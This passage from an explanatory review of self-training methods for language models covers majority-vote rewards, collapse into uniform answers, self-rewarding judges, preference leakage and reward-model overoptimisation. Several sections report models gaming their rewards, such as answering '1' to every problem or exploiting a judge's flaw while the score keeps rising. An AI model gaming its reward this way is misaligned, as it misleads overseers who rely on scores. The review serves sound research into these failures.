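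So the majority answer can change, mainly when the vote is close and training has just begun. But this is not useful correction, because the noise does not depend on which answer is right and can replace a correct majority answer as easily as a wrong one.

### Early gains and later collapse

To study longer training, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small open model, on DAPO-17k, a set of about 17,000 maths problems. At first, majority-vote rewards raised accuracy on three sets of competition problems at least as much as correct labels did. Later, accuracy fell while the majority-vote reward kept rising.

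They also tried four other rewards that a model can calculate from its own output. All five sharpen the model's distribution, but they failed in different ways.

| Reward | What earns a high score | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Giving the most common final answer | Slow decline |
| Self-certainty | Next-token probabilities far from uniform | Slow decline |
| Probability | A high product of all token probabilities | Answers became too short |
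| Trajectory-level entropy | A high average log-probability per token | Repetitive text |
| Token-level entropy | Low average uncertainty about the next token | Repetitive text |

Rewarding a model for the probability it assigns to its output favours short answers. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a 10-token answer has a probability of 0.35 and a 20-token answer only 0.12. Averaging the probability over tokens removes this advantage, but the model can then raise its average by adding predictable, repetitive text.

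He et al. varied the sampling temperature, the batch size, the KL penalty and the number of answers per question. Nearly every setting eventually led to a decline. When they combined the most stable choices, the model still collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the data. In a comparison of seven models, using settings that speed up collapse, the pseudo-rewards became almost entirely wrong after 14 to 195 steps, depending on the model. Models that lasted longer also tended to gain more from training with correct labels, so a short run without labels may help developers choose a base model.

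Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, found a similar pattern with a larger model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Their method, self-rewarded training, also uses majority-vote rewards, based on 32 answers to each question. They trained the model on three sets of maths problems and tested it on separate competition problems. With two of the training sets, its best accuracy matched that of training with correct labels. With the third, the harder DAPO set, its accuracy at first rose as quickly as it did with correct labels. It peaked after about 400 to 600 steps, at 75 per cent of the final accuracy that correct labels produced, and then declined, while the model trained on correct labels kept improving.

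As accuracy collapsed, the majority-vote reward jumped and the model moved sharply away from its starting point. It now wrote almost random text followed by nearly the same final answer to every question. Such a model gets the highest possible reward because all its answers agree. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a Qwen model that, after 846 steps, correctly worked out the mass of sugar for a solution and the top speed of a wheel in two science questions, then gave 0 as its final answer to both. *Co-rewarding* (2025) reports sharp declines under majority-vote training in three Qwen models, including the one that He and colleagues used.

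He et al. attribute the decline to sharpening, but sharpening alone cannot fully explain it. In the 100-question example, accuracy levels off at 60 per cent and never falls below its starting value. If each question kept its initial majority answer, a model's accuracy on its training questions should end up close to that of its first majority vote. Yet for Llama-3.1-8B, the pseudo-rewards were almost entirely wrong by step 40, before the model could have trained on most of its questions. Training on some questions must have changed the majority answers on others from correct to wrong. Majority answers are therefore not stable in ordinary training, and over long runs the changes can make the model much worse.

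Using the starting model's votes as permanent labels keeps the labels from drifting. When Shafayat and colleagues tried this, training remained stable and reached about the same accuracy as self-rewarded training. But fixed labels do not always keep training stable. In an extreme test, He and colleagues updated a model 1,024 times on a single batch of old answers and the votes on them. Its majority-vote reward reached the maximum, while its accuracy on competition problems dropped to zero. One difference is that Shafayat and colleagues' model kept generating new answers to compare with the fixed labels.

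Two other methods avoided collapse. The first was stopping training when accuracy peaked on a small set of problems with known answers, which brings in an outside signal. The second was training only on the easiest third of the DAPO problems, where the first votes are more often right. Choosing these problems by how strongly the model's answers agreed with each other worked as well as choosing them by accuracy.

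### Training on one problem at a time

He and colleagues also tested whether training corrects answers to individual problems. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base separately on each of 25 problems from MATH-500, for 100 passes each, using the average log-probability per token as the reward instead of a majority vote. They then checked the model's answers under greedy decoding. Two answers changed from wrong to right and one from right to wrong. On the other 22 problems, the model grew more confident in the answer it already gave.

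Even the two corrections are compatible with sharpening. Greedy decoding can miss the answer with the highest total probability under the model. On both problems, the solution with the highest reward was usually correct during training, so the model's own scores already favoured the right answer, and training brought its greedy answer into line with them.

These results support the view that self-labelling mostly strengthens existing preferences. They provide little evidence about training on many questions at once, where training on one question could affect answers to others. Zuo and colleagues' majority-vote experiments gave a reason to expect such an effect, because the models became more accurate than their own initial votes. The accuracy of a vote among 64 answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 rose from 66.4 to 85.2 per cent, which could not happen if every question kept its initial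 majority answer.

### Wrong labels that helped on other questions

In another experiment, He and colleagues trained the model on six problems, again one at a time. The highest-reward solutions to these problems were mostly wrong, and training reinforced the mistakes. Yet the model's answers to two problems outside the training set changed from wrong to right.

This result shows that sharpening can spread from one problem to another, but not that it can overcome a firm preference for a wrong answer. The two test problems were the same ones the model had answered correctly after training on them directly. Its highest-reward solutions to them were already usually right, so general sharpening could have been enough to correct its answers.

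A broader test used 32 problems on which the model's most common answer was wrong and had more than 40 per cent of the votes. After the first 100 steps, none of the majority votes used in training was right, yet accuracy on two sets of competition problems still rose. The model cannot have learned correct answers from these labels, but it may have learned to finish its solutions or present its answers in the expected format. Wen and colleagues warned that even random rewards can improve Qwen models. In a study by He and colleagues, training on larger samples of problems led to collapse.

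The best evidence that self-labelling corrects answers comes from Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*. They trained two copies of Qwen3-4B-Base on the same maths problems in the same order, one with majority-vote rewards and the other with correct labels. Each step used 256 problems, with 16 answers per problem. They tested both models on MATH-500, which had almost no overlap with the training problems.

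Before training, the most common of the model's 64 answers to each problem was wrong on 66 of the 134 hardest test problems. After 20 steps of majority-vote training, the most common answer was right on 13 of those 66. Some answers would change without any training, because sampling again can change which answer is most common. Wilson and colleagues estimated how often resampling alone would correct an answer by comparing two halves of the original samples. The correction rate after training was about three times as high. Only about 4 per cent of the most common answers that were right before training became wrong.

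They explain this by noting that each training step adds up the weight changes from all the questions in a batch. They estimate that, in batches of 64 to 128 questions, a question's own reward accounts for less than 1 per cent of the change in the model's answers to it. A wrong label therefore has little effect on its own question, and wrong labels matter mainly if many of them push the weights in the same direction.

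Suppose each of 256 questions contributes a useful push of 0.2 in a shared direction and an error of size 1 in its own random direction. For any one question, the error is five times as large as the useful push. Over the batch, the useful pushes add up to about 51, while the errors partly cancel and add up to only about 16, so the update mostly improves the model.

Wilson and colleagues compared the updates that majority-vote rewards and correct labels would produce from the same answers, and their results fit this account. On five models from the Qwen and Llama families, the two updates pointed in the same direction, within the margin of error, once the researchers had corrected for the random choice of questions. In the first training batch, the combined update was expected to make correct answers more likely on 82 per cent of the questions where the majority answer was wrong. The errors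 would not cancel if they had a common direction, for instance if the wrong labels all favoured longer answers.

This explains how correction can happen without new information about the answers. The model already has the knowledge to solve some problems that it usually gets wrong, and training on other problems makes it apply that knowledge more reliably. Like the gain that Huang and colleagues describe, this one comes from computation, but it can change which answer the model is most likely to give. The per-question theorem does not cover this gain because it treats each question in isolation.

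Still, most of the improvement came from the model's greater confidence. The table shows the gains, in percentage points, on all 500 test problems after 20 steps.

| Training | Accuracy of one answer | Accuracy of a vote among 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Majority-vote rewards | +23.7 | +2.6 |
| Correct labels | +26.2 | +9.9 |

If training only made the model surer of the answers it already favoured, single answers would become more accurate but the majority vote would not. Training on majority-vote labels improved the vote's accuracy about a ninth as much as it improved that of single answers. Compared with majority-vote training, training on correct labels improved single answers only slightly more but improved the vote almost four times as much, so measuring only single answers would hide most of the advantage of correct labels.

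The match between updates also holds only for one step at a time. Wilson and colleagues estimated the errors at nine successive steps and found that they accumulated slightly faster than independent errors would. The effect was small but could matter over hundreds of steps. They trained one model for only 26 steps, so their results do not conflict with a collapse that begins much later.

They also found that labels from the current model are more useful for the next training step than labels from the starting model. At step 20, the starting model's votes were right on 33 per cent of questions and the current model's on 35 per cent. Yet training on the starting model's votes would have provided only 63 per cent of the useful part of the update, compared with 98 per cent for the current model's. In Shafayat and colleagues' experiment, however, labels from the starting model kept training stable,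 so the best choice may depend on how long training continues.

*Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026) also reports gains beyond sharpening for a related method. On four hard benchmarks, the accuracy of the majority vote rose by 2.4 to 3.3 points, and more majorities changed from wrong to right than from right to wrong. On AIME 2025, the share of problems with at least one correct answer in 32 attempts rose by 16.7 points, but that is only five problems out of 30, and chance can produce part of such a gain. If a model has a 1 per cent chance of solving a problem on each attempt, it will fail all 32 attempts 72 per cent of the time. A second set of 32 attempts would then include a correct answer 28 per cent of the time without any training.

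### An experiment that could settle the question

The existing studies leave two main gaps. The per-problem experiments exclude any influence between questions, and Wilson and colleagues' training runs are short and use a model family that can improve even with random rewards. A better experiment would use several model families and maths problems written after the models' pretraining ended. Researchers would use the correct answers only for scoring, except in one comparison run, and never to decide when to stop training.

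Before training, each model would answer every question at least 1,000 times to show which answer was most probable and how large its lead was. A second set of answers would show how often the majority changes by chance. The researchers would then train copies of each model with majority-vote rewards, random rewards and correct labels, on the same questions in the same order. They would keep some questions out of training and also train separate copies on single questions.

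Questions where a wrong answer starts with a clear lead among the model's samples would be the most informative. Sampling noise should rarely overturn such a lead, so a switch to the right answer after training would suggest that self-labelling corrects answers rather than only making the model surer of them.

| Explanation | Clear wrong majorities | Vote accuracy on questions left out of training |
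|---|---|---|
| Sharpening alone | Stay wrong | Does not change |
| A general benefit of training, such as better formatting | Become right about as often with random rewards | Rises about equally with both rewards |
| Correction through other questions | Become right more often with majority-vote rewards, but not when the model trains on one question alone | Rises more with majority-vote rewards |

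The experiment would need many questions. With 66 wrong majorities, as in Wilson and colleagues' test, a correction rate of 20 per cent has a margin of error of about 10 points. With 1,000 wrong majorities, the margin would be about 2.5 points. Training would also have to continue well beyond 1,000 steps, with regular tests, because a model could correct many answers in the first 20 steps and lose all those corrections when it collapsed.

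## How one shared error can take over every answer

Whether majority-vote training collapses depends on how many problems the model trains on. He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on random subsets of DAPO-17k containing between 32 and 16,384 problems, for 600 steps each, with 32 problems per step. Training was stable with 128 problems or fewer, but with 512 or more, the majority-vote reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. Training collapsed with all three random seeds on 512 problems and with none on 32.

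After 1,200 steps on DAPO, the collapsed model of Shafayat and colleagues answered 1 to every problem. Theories that consider one question at a time do not predict this. In the theorem by He and colleagues, and in a similar result in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, the model settles on the most probable answer to each question, so questions with different majority answers should keep different answers. The reward does not favour giving the same answer to every question either, because a model earns the full reward if it always answers a given question in the same way, whatever it answers to the others.

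He and colleagues suggest that training on a small set of problems produces only local overfitting, while training on a large set changes the model's behaviour in general. After 600 steps on 32 problems, the KL divergence from the starting model was 0.057, and with 512 problems it was about twice that. Shafayat and colleagues conjecture that votes on a small set soon become unanimous, which ends the training signal, while a large set keeps providing new questions on which the model is rewarded for consistency. Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, expresses a similar idea in equations.

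### Many questions, one shared parameter

In the simplest version of the model, there are N questions with two possible answers, plus and minus. The policy answers plus with probability p, which corresponds to log-odds z = ln(p/(1 − p)). It samples three answers to a question and rewards those that match the majority. The average push on z, called the drift, is

F(z) = p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

The factor p(1 − p) is small when the model is nearly certain, because an update then has little effect. The factor 2p − 1 comes from the vote. A plus answer is in the majority unless both other answers are minus, so its probability of being in the majority is 1 − (1 − p)². For a minus answer the probability is 1 − p², and the difference is 2p − 1. The drift is zero at p = 0.5, peaks at 0.096 when p is 0.79, and falls to 0.043 at p = 0.95. For a question trained alone, the drift always favours the answer that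 is already ahead.

The questions are linked because one network answers them all. Ding represents this by writing the log-odds of question i as

z_i = u_i + λv

Here u_i affects only question i, v affects every question, and λ sets the strength of the shared effect. In a language model, v could represent a preference for a particular number, short answers or a certain format.

Each training step averages the updates from a batch of questions. A question's own parameter changes only when that question is in the batch, so on average it receives a 1/N share of the training signal. The shared parameter changes at every step and collects the signal from all the questions. With step size η, the log-odds of each question therefore change at the rate

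(η/N)·F(z_i) + ηλ²·(average of F over all questions)

The first term increases the model's confidence in its current answer to that question, and the second moves its answers to all questions in the same direction.

### Why a shared push grows

Suppose half the questions start with log-odds of a and the other half with −a. Their drifts cancel, so the second term is zero. Now let sampling noise raise all the log-odds by 0.1. The table shows how the drifts change.

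| Starting log-odds | Drift where plus leads | Drift where minus leads | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and −0.5 | +0.0666 | −0.0474 | +0.0192 |
| 2.0 and −2.0 | +0.0760 | −0.0837 | −0.0077 |

In both rows, the shift makes the model surer of its plus answers and less sure of its minus answers. When the model is undecided on the questions, a surer answer produces a stronger drift, so the drift from the plus answers outweighs the drift from the minus answers and the shift grows. But when the model is already confident, a surer answer produces a weaker drift, and the shift shrinks. The switch from growing to shrinking happens at the peak of F, where the log-odds are ln(2 + √3), or about 1.32.

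This growth is temporary because each question is also moving towards certainty, and the shared shift stops growing once the questions' log-odds pass 1.32 in either direction. With N questions, each question's own parameter receives only 1/N of the signal, so questions in a larger set take longer to reach that point. The growth rate of the shared shift does not depend on N, so the shift has more time to grow in a larger set.

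Dividing one rate by the other and adding up the growth until the log-odds reach 1.32 shows that the shift is multiplied by

[F*/F(a)]^(λ²N)

where F* is the peak drift, 0.096. If the shift starts at a small value δ, it reaches about 1, enough to overturn the answers on the losing side, when

N = ln(1/δ) / (λ² · ln[F*/F(a)])

This example uses λ = 0.2 and δ = 0.01. If the log-odds start at 0.5 (a probability of 62 per cent for the favoured answer), F(a) is 0.058 and the critical number is about 224 questions. With 100 questions, the shift would grow only about eightfold, to 0.08. If the log-odds start at 1.0 (a probability of 73 per cent), the drift is close to its peak and the critical number is about 2,000. If they start above 1.32, there is no critical number.

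Above the threshold, every question ends up with the same answer, whichever one the first small shift happened to favor. Accuracy then equals the share of questions for which that answer is right. That share is half in a balanced two-answer test, but probably close to zero for competition problems with many possible answers.

The same reasoning fits the experiment by He and colleagues. Over 600 steps, the model trained on each problem 600 times when the set had 32 problems, but only about 38 times when it had 512. With the larger set, the model therefore had much less chance to settle its answers to individual problems, while the shared parameters received just as many updates.

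### Simulations of the model

Ding simulated the process with real sampling, voting and batches, starting with the right answer ahead on 80 per cent of questions. In runs that collapsed, the reward rose to 0.999 while accuracy fell from 80 to 50 per cent. Tripling or quadrupling the number of questions raised the probability of collapse from near 0 to near 1.

The formula predicts the main trends correctly but not the exact threshold. At λ = 0.2 and starting log-odds of 0.5, it predicts a threshold of 224 questions, but the simulated threshold was about 100. Part of the gap comes from an approximation in the formula, since solving the equations exactly, without noise, gives about 175 for δ = 0.01. The rest is probably because sampling noise creates an initial shift larger than 0.01.

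Other settings moved the threshold roughly as predicted:

- Weakening the coupling λ from 0.28 to 0.035 raised the threshold from 60 to 5,750 questions.
- Batches 16 times as large raised it only from 355 to 765.
- Voting among 16 answers instead of three roughly tripled it.
- With Adam, an optimiser that developers commonly use for language models, the threshold at λ = 0.2 was about 900.

When every question started with log-odds above 1.32, no answer changed, even in runs ten times as long. But a set with high log-odds on only most of its questions could still collapse. With log-odds of 2.0 on 70 per cent of questions and 0.3 on the rest, the threshold was about 14,700.

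A different kind of coupling can protect against collapse. If training on one question makes the model surer of its current answers to the others, all the answers leave the undecided range sooner. In the simulations, strong enough coupling of this kind prevented collapse at every size tested, up to 32,768 questions, although it does not correct wrong answers.

### Tests on a small Transformer

Ding then trained small Transformers, which have the same basic architecture as language models, to decide whether the first three of six digits have a larger sum than the last three. Ding first trained them briefly with correct labels, then without labels by majority vote. Ding counted a run as collapsed if more than three-quarters of the training questions had the same answer at the end.

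One network reached 82 per cent accuracy with labels. It then collapsed in none of six runs on 16 questions, but in all six on 512 or more. Raising the sampling temperature, which makes the model less sure of its answers, led to more collapses.

Ding removed the shared direction by running the network on each input twice, the second time with the input's two halves swapped, and using the difference between the two outputs. A push that raises both outputs equally then cancels out. None of the 168 runs collapsed. Adding a trainable number to every output restored a shared direction, and 132 of 168 runs collapsed with a weak version of this change, as did 335 of 336 with stronger versions.

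This evidence is weaker than it appears, because the design rules out the collapsed state itself as well as the route to it. The subtraction forces the network to give opposite answers to an input and its swapped version, so it cannot answer plus to everything. Collapses also increase with a stronger shared direction, which is more informative because both the weak and the strong versions allow uniform answers.

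Ding also tried a bonus for varied answers, which rewards the model when plus and minus are equally common across a batch. Without the bonus, seven of eight runs collapsed. With a bonus stronger than the theory requires, none of 24 runs collapsed, but accuracy still fell to about chance. The network had learned a rule that gave confident, balanced answers but had little to do with the sums. Many directions in the network's weights can move large groups of answers together. The bonus blocked the one that moves them all the same way, but the next strongest could still grow.

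### How far the account can be trusted

Ding did not test a pretrained language model, and the theory gave poor forecasts even for the small networks. Ding measured each network before majority-vote training, ran a simulation with matching settings, and compared the predicted majority outcome with the real one in 154 combinations of network and dataset size. The two agreed in 71 per cent of cases, while always predicting collapse would have been right in 73 per cent.

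The forecasts were better at ranking risk. In pairs of one run that collapsed and one that did not, the forecast risk was higher for the collapsed run about 87 per cent of the time. Much of that success came from forecasting low risk for networks with no shared direction, which were very unlikely to collapse anyway.

The forecast missed collapses in 43 combinations and predicted a collapse that did not happen in just one. One network started out so confident that the theory predicted almost no growth in a shared push, yet 17 of its 42 runs collapsed. One reason for the missed collapses is that training changes how strongly questions affect one another. In another network, the protective coupling fell from 0.42 to 0.07 in the first pass through the data. The confident network changed much less, so its collapses remain unexplained.

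Nobody has measured λ for language models. In Ding's simulation, the threshold at λ = 0.1 was 536 questions, close to the range in which He and colleagues saw collapse begin. But Ding chose that value of λ, so the match is not evidence. He and colleagues measured rewards and their accuracy, which do not show whether the answers had become uniform.

Other results on language models fit the predicted role of confidence. Shafayat and colleagues avoided collapse within their training budget by using only the easiest third of DAPO. When they chose those problems by the starting model's accuracy, the reward quickly levelled off at about 0.9. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, only a maths-specialised model trained on maths problems stayed stable under long majority-vote training. But confident votes are also more often right, so these results cannot separate the effect of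 confidence from that of accurate labels.

### When a separate model does the judging

The runaway growth in Ding's model requires labels that change as the policy changes. When the answers shift towards plus, the votes shift too and then reward the shift. A frozen judge breaks this link. Permanent labels from the starting model also break it, and they kept training stable for Shafayat and colleagues. The critical number of questions and the boundary at 1.32 therefore do not apply to a frozen judge.

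Shared parameters still have an advantage when the judge is frozen. Suppose the judge favours one kind of answer by the same amount on every question. In Ding's equations, this bias moves each answer λ²N times as much through the shared parameter as through the question's own parameter. With λ = 0.2 and 1,000 questions, that is 40 times as much. The bias is present from the first step and does not have to grow out of noise.

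Wilson and colleagues measured the effect of such a shared bias, using answers from Qwen3-1.7B-Base. They compared the expected update under altered labels with the one under correct labels by taking the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. Randomly flipping 20 per cent of the labels left the cosine at about 1. Flipping the same share by a rule that marked the longest correct answers wrong and the shortest wrong answers right reduced it to 0.29. Flipping 31 per cent by that rule reduced it to −0.13, so the update pointed slightly away from the correct one. With an off-the-shelf reward model, the cosine was 0.98, a small but measurable shortfall.

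A judge replaced after every round is harder to classify because its labels stay fixed within a round but can change between rounds. The feedback could therefore return more slowly, but Ding's equations do not cover this case.

Labels that are only partly separate from the answers they grade may also help. *Co-rewarding* uses votes on rephrased versions of the questions as labels, and its voting accuracy on MATH stayed stable while that of plain majority voting collapsed. Ding's model does not readily explain this, because a model that answers 1 to everything also gives the same answer after rephrasing.

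### A test on a large language model

Ding says the most important next step is a test on a small pretrained language model. A convincing test would also include a large model and start by repeating He and colleagues' experiment on both, with more dataset sizes between 128 and 512. Researchers would record the reward, the accuracy, and how often the most common answer appears across all questions. Before training, they would measure each model's confidence on each question and the coupling between questions, and publish a predicted threshold for each model.

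They could then keep the number of questions at 512 and vary only the model's initial confidence. The confident and undecided sets should have equal shares of correct majority votes, to separate the effect of confidence from that of accuracy. Ding's account predicts that the undecided set will collapse first.

The coupling needs a separate test, in which researchers could remove from each update the part that makes the same answer more likely on every question. In a control run, they would remove an equally large part in a random direction. If Ding is right, only the first removal should stop the model from giving the same answer to every question. Accuracy might still fall because of another shared direction, as it did in the small network.

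Measurements during training could show whether a shared error grows before the reward jumps. Wilson and colleagues tracked errors over nine steps of majority-vote training and found that they had an average cosine of 0.03 with one another, compared with 0.001 for a random reward. This is consistent with a small shared error early in training, but does not show that the error favours one answer or keeps growing.

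If collapse depends on distance from the starting model, as He and colleagues propose, a model trained on 32 problems should also collapse once longer training has moved it as far as the 512-problem run. Under Ding's account, it should stay stable because its answers will have settled long before then. Ding's account would be wrong for language models if uniform answers appeared at the same dataset size whatever the model's initial confidence, and even with the shared part of each update removed.

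## Whether the judge improves along with the model it judges

Majority voting works only when answers can match exactly, as the final answers to maths problems can. Essays and pieces of advice never match exactly, so a loop that trains on them needs a judge to score them. If the judge stays the same while the model improves, it may eventually be unable to tell the model's good answers from its better ones. Yuan and colleagues tried to avoid this by having one model both write and judge the answers, and they reported that training improved it at both.

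### One model in two roles

Yuan and colleagues started from Llama 2 70B and took their seed data from Open Assistant, a public collection of conversations that people wrote and ranked. They used about 3,200 highly ranked answers to train the model to follow instructions and another 1,630 examples to train it to judge answers. Open Assistant has rankings but no scores or written justifications, so they generated those with a model trained on the 3,200 answers. They kept an evaluation only if its scores ranked the answers in the same order as people had.

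The judge can award one point each for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise, and the loop averages three scorings. Before training on any judging examples, the model agreed with human rankings on 65.1 per cent of pairs when the prompt asked it to add up points, but on only 26.6 per cent when the prompt presented the five-point scale as a list of options.

Yuan and colleagues count three iterations, but the first is ordinary training on the seed data. Only the second and third use self-made labels, with Model 2 trained on labels from Model 1 and Model 3 on labels from Model 2.

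| | Answers only | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added training data | 3,200 human answers | 1,630 judging examples | 3,964 pairs labelled by Model 1 | 6,942 pairs labelled by Model 2 |
| Pairs ranked as people ranked them (%) | 65.1 | 78.7 | 80.4 | 81.7 |
| Full rankings that match exactly (%) | 10.1 | 13.1 | 14.3 | 14.3 |
| Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo (%) | – | 9.94 | 15.38 | 20.44 |

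The win rates come from AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark in which GPT-4 compares two models' answers to 805 prompts. The paper's authors also compared answers to 50 prompts without knowing which model had written them, and the later models had a larger advantage over the model trained on answers alone.

The judge improved even though the loop added no new judging examples. Yuan and colleagues suggest that a model that follows instructions better also judges better, because a request to score an answer is itself an instruction.

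### Small gains over two rounds

Most of the judge's improvement came from human data. The seed examples raised its agreement with people by 13.6 points, while the two self-labelled rounds added 3.0 points in total, 1.7 in the first and 1.3 in the second. For comparison, an accuracy of 80 per cent measured on 500 independent pairs has a margin of error of about 3.5 points. Two gains are too few to establish a trend, but if each round added three-quarters as much as the one before, agreement would level off at about 86 per cent. Yuan and colleagues expect the effect to saturate.

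The judge is also tested on the same pairs of answers in every round, all written by people for Open Assistant. In the loop, it compares answers from a model that keeps changing. It could become slightly better at the test while the comparisons used for training become too hard for it.

Longer answers could also explain the rising win rates. Model 3's average answer was 2.3 times as long as Model 1's, and judges often give longer answers higher scores. On tests with correct answers, scores mostly stayed flat or fell. From Model 1 to Model 3, accuracy fell from 60.3 to 57.7 per cent on school maths problems, from 57.5 to 53.1 on a set of hard science questions, and from 35.5 to 31.9 on general knowledge questions. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the training mainly helps a model make better use of knowledge it already has. They call their results preliminary because they ran the loop only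 once, with one model.

The loop also had outside help beyond the seed data, because its new prompts came from Llama 2-Chat 70B, which Meta had trained with a large set of human preference labels.

### When good and bad answers become alike

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, ran a similar loop with Llama 3.1 8B for four self-labelled rounds. The model wrote seven answers to each prompt. A separate model, GPT-4o-mini, also scored the chosen and rejected answers in each training pair. The gap between their scores shrank to a ninth of its original size because training had improved the worst answers along with the best.

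This weakens training with DPO. For one pair, the gradient of the DPO loss is

−β · (1 − σ(r̂)) · [∇log p(chosen) − ∇log p(rejected)]

where r̂ measures how much more strongly the model favours the chosen answer than the reference model does, and σ turns that into a number between 0 and 1. The difference in brackets sets the direction of the update. Wang, Wang and colleagues prove that it is at most a constant times the distance between the model's internal representations of the two answers. When the representations converge, the gradient should vanish. The constant can be different for every pair, though, so the conclusion also requires that it doesn't grow as the distance shrinks.

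A narrow gap in quality between two answers also makes the label less informative. Suppose a judge's score equals an answer's true quality plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. If two answers differ in quality by 1.8, the judge ranks them correctly 90 per cent of the time, and the label carries about 0.53 bits of information about which is better. If they differ by 0.2, the judge is right 56 per cent of the time, and the label carries about 0.009 bits. Narrowing the gap ninefold removes more than 98 per cent of the information, even though the judge scores each answer as accurately as before.

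The remedy is to take the two halves of a pair from different points in the training history.

1. The current model and the initial model each write seven answers, and the current model scores them all.
2. The current model's best answer becomes the chosen one. The rejected one is the lowest-scoring answer from either model, which is often one of the initial model's.
3. These pairs train a temporary "future" model, which writes seven more answers. If the current model scores one of them above the chosen answer, it takes that answer's place.
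4. The current model trains on the improved pairs.

Each round of this method needs two training runs, so Wang, Wang and colleagues compared two rounds of it with four of the ordinary loop. The method's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 was 29.4 per cent, against 19.7 for the ordinary loop. Most of the benefit came from the old rejected answers, since four rounds without the future model reached 29.1 per cent. The method helped less with a larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, where the win rate was 33.7 per cent against 32.9.

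The ordinary loop still improved the model as the gap between chosen and rejected answers narrowed. The model's win rate was 6.0 per cent before self-labelling and rose in each of the four rounds, to 11.0, 15.7, 17.1 and 19.7 per cent. Its score on another benchmark, Arena-Hard, peaked in the third round. The narrowing gap therefore probably slows improvement well before stopping it.

### Judges that favour familiar answers

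Even when two answers differ clearly, a judge may prefer one because it resembles the judge's own writing. This is usually called self-preference, and it can extend to models that learned from the judge. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied judges whose own answers had been used to train the models they compared. They collected answers to 30,000 prompts from each of GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, then trained copies of two smaller pretrained models, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B, on one set of answers each. The three large models then compared the resulting students with one another.

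Li and colleagues compare the win rate a judge gives its own student with the average of both judges' rates for that student. If GPT-4o gives its student a win rate of 60 per cent and Gemini gives that student 40 per cent, the average is 50 per cent, and GPT-4o's rate is 20 per cent above it. The leakage score is the mean of this excess across the two judges.

| Pair of judges | Mistral 7B students (%) | Qwen 2.5 14B students (%) |
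|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6 | 27.9 |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4 | 21.9 |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1 | 1.7 |

An excess of 27.9 per cent means that a student wins almost 1.8 times as often under its own teacher as under the other judge. The near-zero scores for GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 show that the effect depends on the models involved. Two judges that favour similar answers would also produce a near-zero score, even if both were biased. The score does not measure which judge is closer to human opinion. Li and colleagues also found more leakage when model-written answers made up more of the training data, and they found the most in the smallest students. They suggest that small models mainly learn surface features such as format.

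In a self-rewarding loop, the judge and the student are the same model. A general bias toward the model's own style would do little harm, because both answers in a pair come from that model and benefit equally. But a judge that favours the model's most typical answers would sharpen the model's output, as the log-probability reward of Fu and colleagues does.

Using the initial model's answers as the rejected ones could make self-preference worse. The judge's preference for the current model's style cancels out when both answers come from that model, but not when one comes from the initial model. The judge could then prefer the newer answer for its style alone, and the gap between the scores would still look large enough to be useful.

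The evidence from Wang, Wang and colleagues' experiments has a related problem, because GPT-4o scored the 1,871 examples used to train the first model as a judge and also determined the final win rates. Both the ordinary loop and the new method used those examples, so comparing the two is probably fairer than relying on either win rate alone.

Shared factual errors are harder to detect than shared style. If a model has wrongly learned that a medicine is safe, it may recommend the medicine in every answer and then, as judge, give those answers full marks, so the scores would not reveal the mistake.

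### How training finds a judge's mistakes

Keeping the judge separate and frozen prevents its standards from drifting with the policy, but also leaves its mistakes in place for training to exploit. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes the usual result, which researchers call overoptimisation. Training against a fixed reward model nearly always raises the score, but answers get better by human standards only for a time and then often get worse.

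The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty shows why the decline comes late. It multiplies each answer's probability by e^(r/β). Suppose 20 per cent of a model's answers are good, with a true quality and a score of 1. Another 79.9 per cent are ordinary, with 0 for both. The remaining 0.1 per cent exploit a flaw in the judge and score 3, although their true quality is −2.

| Penalty weight β | Average score | Average true quality | Answers that exploit the flaw (%) |
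|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.37 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 15 |
| 0.25 | 2.86 | −1.80 | 93 |

Mild training mostly favours good answers because they far outnumber the bad answers that the judge scores highly. Stronger training favours the answers with the highest scores, even if they were rare at the start. The judge's average score rises throughout, so it can't be used to detect this shift.

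The example also suggests labeling fresh answers from the current model, so that the judge's training data includes the mistakes that recent training has made common. A set of 1,000 pairs from the original model would contain about two answers that exploit the flaw, too few for a reward model to learn from. After training with β = 0.5, a new set of the same size would contain about 300.

### Retraining the judge on fresh labels

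Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested this remedy over four rounds of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They replaced the human labellers with a reward model of 7 billion parameters, known as a gold model because its scores are treated as the truth. The policy had 410 million parameters, and most of the judges had 70 million. In each round, the gold model labelled pairs of the current policy's answers to 1,000 prompts. The researchers then trained a new judge on those labels and trained the policy against that judge.

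In the first round, the policy's true score collapsed below zero once the policy had moved far from its starting point, at a KL divergence of about 200. By the fourth round, policies that restarted from the same initial weights each time kept a positive score at that distance with every method of combining labels. Training each new judge on the labels from all the rounds worked better than using only the latest labels or a same-sized mixture of old and new ones, so the advantage of pooling seems to come mainly from having more labels.

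Averaging the scores of the judges from all rounds did not work as well as pooled labels. With the small judges, it did about as well as using the latest judge alone. With judges of 160 million parameters, both averaging and taking the lowest score any judge gave came close to pooled labels by the fourth round. Judges from successive rounds may share too many mistakes for averaging to help much.

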